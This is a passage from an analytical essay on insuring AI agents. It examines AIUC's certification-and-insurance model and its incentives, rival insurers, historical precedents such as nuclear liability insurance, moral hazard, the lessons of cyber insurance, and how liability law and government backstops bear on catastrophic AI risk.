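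If the vendor wants only the certificate, AIUC collects $50,000 and has no claims to pay. This could be common. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that insurance might make sense only for the riskier ones. When an agent is certified but uninsured, AIUC risks its reputation, as Moody's did, rather than a payout.

The commission may also depend less on profit than Dattani suggested. According to Why You Should Join, firms in AIUC's position typically earn most of their revenue as a percentage of the premiums they bring in, and may also get a bonus for low losses. If AIUC earned 15 percent of premiums and 5 percent of profits, the weak vendor would bring in $65,000 in fees and commission and reduce AIUC's profit share by about $22,000, so AIUC would gain by accepting it. The founders' defense therefore depends on contract terms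 they haven't published.

AIUC also has less reason than the carriers to worry about how large the losses in a very bad year would be. If the faulty model update described earlier pushes claims to $16 million, the carriers lose about $8 million, while AIUC, under the 20 percent arrangement, loses the $600,000 it would have earned. Kvist added that carriers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and that it would go out of business, which is a serious deterrent for a startup. But AIUC would be equally ruined whether the carriers lost $8 million or $800 million.

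The carriers therefore have the strongest reason to check AIUC's work. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers shouldn't choose and pay their own certifiers, and that mandatory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. AIUC's arrangement only partly does this, because the carriers supply the capital and AIUC does most of the assessing. A carrier could ask for the raw test results or hire someone to repeat a sample of the tests, but it isn't known whether any do.

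Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that AIUC had kept its technical tests in-house because it is hard to know whether others have run them rigorously, but that it was starting to open them to other firms. The concern is reasonable, and buyers could have it about AIUC's own testing too.

### How rival insurers divide the work

Armilla's arrangement is the closest to AIUC's and is better documented. Lloyd's company listing, *Armilla AI*, describes it as a managing general agent and a coverholder, meaning that Lloyd's insurers have authorized it to issue policies for them. Armilla has publicly named at least one of those insurers, Chaucer, in *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*. Armilla now advertises limits of up to $25 million, half of AIUC's maximum. Every policy includes a certification of the AI system, and Armilla says it draws on more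 than 500 evaluations. Armilla therefore has much the same conflict of interest as AIUC, but a customer can find out who would pay a claim.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup that launched in October 2026 with $10 million, sells to companies that use agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), it lists a company's agents, checks each decision they make against the company's rules, and blocks any decision that breaks them. It measures an agent's risk again whenever the model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains. Jesús Santos, a co-founder, said that assessing agents at a single point in time "seems useless" at the current pace of development.

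By watching agents at work, Harbor could measure how often real users push an agent toward failure, which red teaming can't do. It could also notice a bad model update sooner than a quarterly test would. But a bank has to let Harbor inspect every decision its agents make, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate requires nothing from the bank. Harbor hasn't said who pays its claims. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026), a trade-press profile, describes Harbor as a managing general agent, which would mean an outside carrier bears the losses.

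Large carriers can also insure AI agents without such a partner. Why You Should Join notes that Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re joined Google to offer AI cover to its cloud customers. It says such carriers mostly assess AI risk through questionnaires and add the cover to existing cyber or technology policies. A questionnaire can't reveal that a safeguard doesn't work, so these carriers know less about each agent than AIUC does, though they bear the losses from their own mistakes.

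## The argument that insurance makes AI safer

AIUC's founders argue that whoever pays for AI's failures will work to prevent them, so a large market for AI insurance would make AI safer. They made the case in a July 2025 essay called *Underwriting Superintelligence*, which shares its title with their later podcast interview. In outline:

1. Insurers pay when an insured AI system fails, so they profit by predicting failures accurately and making them rarer.
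2. To do that, they fund standards, which set out the precautions worth taking, and audits, which check that companies take them.
3. They can then refuse companies that skip the precautions and charge safer companies less.
4. AI companies need insurance to win customers, so they take the precautions.
5. A growing insurance market therefore makes AI safer while also helping it spread.

Audits and claims would show which precautions work, better standards would make prices more accurate, and more companies would then buy cover. The founders call this loop the incentive flywheel.

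Supporters prefer insurance to voluntary commitments because a company racing its rivals can break a promise that carries no penalty. They also doubt that legislation will work well. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Cristian Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that government rules will either be so broad that they stifle innovation or quickly go out of date. Trout is a policy researcher who now works at AIUC. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shortened law-review article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, adds that regulators usually know no more than private firms do, and that they aren't paid for performance.

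Trout and his co-authors cite the recent example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to cover customers' copyright liability for using its AI tools. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Buyers evidently reward a seller who accepts liability. But these companies were backing their own products, so the example is weak evidence that insurers make anything safer.

AIUC began with agents, but the essay describes plans to extend its approach to data centers and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on. The losses at stake would then include catastrophes as well as mistaken refunds.

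### The historical cases

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first mutual (policyholder-owned) fire insurer. Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging brick construction, spreading fire-prevention practices and improving firefighting equipment. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains why an insurer might do this when homeowners wouldn't. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but its owner has little reason to pay for that protection. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all of the houses. Franklin had already organized volunteer firefighters in 1736, so the insurer wasn't solely responsible for the improvements.

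Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent for AIUC-1. Insurers funded it to study the fire hazards of electricity, and it wrote standards and certified products such as light bulbs. It left selling insurance to the insurers, whereas AIUC wants to earn money from both its standard and insurance.

The founders overstate the effect of crash testing. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it later rated cars for crashworthiness and lobbied for airbags. Trout and his co-authors say this contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But most of that fall came before the institute existed. American roads had about 18 deaths per 100 million miles in 1925 and about 5 in 1960.

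Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more cautious about these examples. He thinks car insurers succeeded because a few covered most of the market and could agree to fund research together, which he calls "the exception, not the rule." He also finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals like Franklin's, which are owned by their policyholders. AIUC's customers buy from outside carriers, so AIUC lacks the ownership structure of the best precedents.

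Nuclear power is the most relevant precedent for catastrophic AI risks, but it took a law to bring insurers into that market. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and nobody was selling it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled who was liable for an accident, required plants to carry insurance, and promised government money for losses above the private cover. Insurers then formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers still inspect each plant and add a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. According to Trout, the pool's ratings match the public regulator's reports fairly well. AIUC wants to use red teaming much as the pool uses these inspections.

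Trout also credits nuclear insurers with foresight. A 1981 study estimated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The most recent government report at the time had put it at once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. The comparison may overstate their foresight, because premiums usually include expenses and a margin for uncertainty, which make the implied risk look higher. The study also came out after the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania.

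Private insurance did not fully cover the Three Mile Island cleanup, contrary to the founders' claim. In *Financial and Operational Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981), GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, estimated the total cost at about $1.034 billion and expected $570 million of it to remain unfunded at the end of that year. Even if insurance had supplied all the rest, it would have covered only 45 percent of the total. GAO also found that insurance had paid for nearly all the work done up to then, which may be the source of the claim.

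The insurance money was limited, though. Boland (1982), testifying to the Senate for GAO, said the estimated cost of the cleanup had risen from $133 million to more than $1 billion. The plant's owner had planned to spend $117 million on the cleanup in 1982 but cut that to $66 million for lack of outside help. Under a cost-sharing plan, other utilities were to give $192 million and Pennsylvania and New Jersey $45 million, while the federal government had committed $123 million for research at the site. *Three Mile Island-2*, a history by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says ratepayers, taxpayers and the nuclear industry spent $1 billion on removing the fuel.

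The claim also confuses two kinds of insurance. Price-Anderson cover pays for harm to the public, while the owner of a damaged plant relies on property insurance to clean it up. GAO considered increasing property insurance the most important step toward paying for any future accident.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful once someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and adjusting premiums. If those efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard adds, insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

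For example, suppose an AI developer can spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so a developer rich enough to pay for the whole accident would buy the safeguard without insurance. If that developer then takes out full cover at a fixed premium, the safeguard no longer saves it money, and it may drop the safeguard. An insurer could offer $5 million off the premium to any developer that has the safeguard. The developer would then buy the safeguard again, but that would only return the risk to its level before the developer bought insurance.

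A developer with only $100 million can't lose more than that, however large the accident. The safeguard would save it just $500,000 a year, so it won't spend the $1 million. If the law requires this developer to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer offers the same $5 million discount, the developer will buy the safeguard and the chance of an accident will halve. Insurance makes the world safer here because the developer had too little reason to be careful without it.

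Trout concludes that insurance has much less potential to reduce harm where other pressures already make companies careful. He says this applies to small losses and to product accidents, in which the victims are the company's own customers. Customers can leave a vendor whose product hurts them, so the vendor has a reason to be careful even without an insurer. AIUC started with agents whose typical failures, such as a false answer or an unauthorized refund, are small and hurt the vendor's customers. Studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews are consistent with his conclusion. Insurance reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills, but it sometimes increased the harm from small, frequent pollution or reduced it only slightly.

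Trout's paper offers more support for AIUC's certificates. When buyers can't tell how safe a product is, a third party with money at stake can credibly inform them, and Trout lists this among the few things insurers can clearly do for product safety. So AIUC may help a bank choose an agent even if its insurance prevents few accidents.

Trout expects insurers to help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. AI developers are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also benefits its rivals. A single disaster could discredit the whole industry, yet every company would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout doesn't think the largest developers are short of money, since they could probably survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover.

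He doesn't expect the market to provide this insurance by itself. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few would cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects most to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He therefore proposes that the law require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion each for named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. They couldn't satisfy the requirement with a "captive," an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

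Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and let them police one another. If they didn't, the government could force insurers into a joint pool. He thinks that instead requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of coverage each for all sorts of harm would achieve little, because insurers would give each one too little attention. AIUC's market looks more like the version he rejects. AIUC covers many vendors for everyday failures, and its advertised maximum is $50 million. Insurers told Trout that a policy starts to get special attention at roughly $100 million. AIUC's own testing partly makes up for the lack of insurer attention.

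Trout finished the research before he joined AIUC, and AIUC didn't fund it, although he thanks Dattani for comments. His conclusions don't particularly favor his employer, since neither a mutual nor a government-backed pool would need AIUC to design its policies.

The founders reply that insuring small risks builds the confidence to insure large ones. The history of cyber insurance partly supports this. Carriers began with limited policies and expanded them as they learned, but decades later most still set low limits or exclude catastrophes. Confidence in AIUC's tests could carry over to larger policies, but carriers would learn almost nothing from a history of mistaken refunds about the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. The founders' argument is stronger for a catastrophe in which one bad model update makes hundreds of agents fail at once, because the individual failures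 would be ordinary ones, and carriers could learn what each costs from AIUC's claims records.

There may be little time to build confidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which would make agents harder to insure each year.

### What skeptics learned from cyber insurance

Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think advocates expect far too much of insurers. In their view, insurers mostly limit the extra harm that insurance itself creates, as the discount did for the rich developer, and seldom reduce losses below what they would have been without insurance. Competition is one obstacle. As Trout summarizes their point, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. AIUC partly avoids this problem by charging vendors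 for certification, so it doesn't have to recover the cost through premiums.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, an August 2025 paper about the lessons of cybersecurity. They recall that the Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would study claims to learn which defenses worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers never found a reliable way to reward good security.

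Many companies hid their incidents, and attackers changed tactics so quickly that old data lost its value. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, in which a company might truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication even though some of its old accounts lack it. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security didn't get a lower premium. In the earlier example, the developer with $100 million would still refuse the safeguard if its premium depended only on its size. Then a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise.

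Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where data is scarce, systems are harder to assess and one faulty model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, ten years after the experts met.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to demand certain defenses, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums rise as a company deploys more AI, which discourages reckless expansion. He also points out that cyber insurance makes money. In 2017, a year with two major attacks, claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. But an insurer can make money by charging enough for a risk without reducing it, so Trout's point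 about profits doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint.

AIUC's testing addresses Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires, but their point about competition is harder to answer. They expect insurers in a fast-growing market to skip expensive assessments, as the large carriers that rely on questionnaires already do. A vendor can buy from those carriers unless its customers insist on AIUC-1.

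Insurers may even benefit from some kinds of harm. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that when insurers pay ransoms, they fund further attacks, which increase the demand for insurance. Insurers want losses they can predict and charge for, which aren't always the smallest ones.

Both sides agree that companies should have to disclose more. Trout welcomed SB 53, the September 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to report their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law, unlike an earlier bill, doesn't focus on making developers liable for harm.

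### Liability, safe harbors and losses too large to insure

A company has little reason to buy liability insurance if nobody can make it pay for the harm it causes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments that give their writers' own views, criticizes a California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of harm. Insurance "likely will not work without liability," they write. If the law imposes liability, insurance also helps ensure that victims get paid.

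AIUC objects to safe harbors, which protect companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions, for much the same reason. Under California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, a developer with a certificate from a state-approved private body could have used it as a defense in court. If a company wins its lawsuits this way, its insurer has few claims to pay, and so has little reason to check whether the company is still careful. AIUC has a commercial interest in opposing safe harbors because it wants to sell liability insurance. But the objection isn't purely self-serving, since a safe harbor would also increase demand for certificates, which AIUC sells.

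The kind of liability also matters. Where victims must prove negligence, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry could then save money by keeping normal practice lax. Insurers can also spend on lawyers instead of safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case the findings proved negligence. Trout therefore favors making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. If courts started to judge vendors by AIUC-1, AIUC could be tempted in the same way to keep its standard easy to meet.

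None of this helps with losses beyond what anyone could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million. The essay proposes punitive damages, which are added to victims' compensation as a deterrent. Human extinction is an even harder case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout accepts that extinction is uninsurable, but argues that precautions against smaller disasters would also make it less likely if the two have related causes.

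The founders propose capping private insurance and having the government cover losses above the cap. CSIS similarly recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop, modeled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop could persuade insurers to offer more cover, as it did for nuclear power. It could also make developers and insurers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. Trout cites evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, created after the September 11 attacks, made insurers less careful. Both that program and Price-Anderson charge essentially flat rates, so a safer company saves little.

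Trout would have the government charge each developer according to its risk. The charge would work like a tax on dangerous activity and could pay for safety research. It would therefore be useful even against extinction, where a payout would be worthless. But someone would have to estimate the risk. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well once they have recognized them, but badly when they haven't thought of them. Before September 11, for example, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge.
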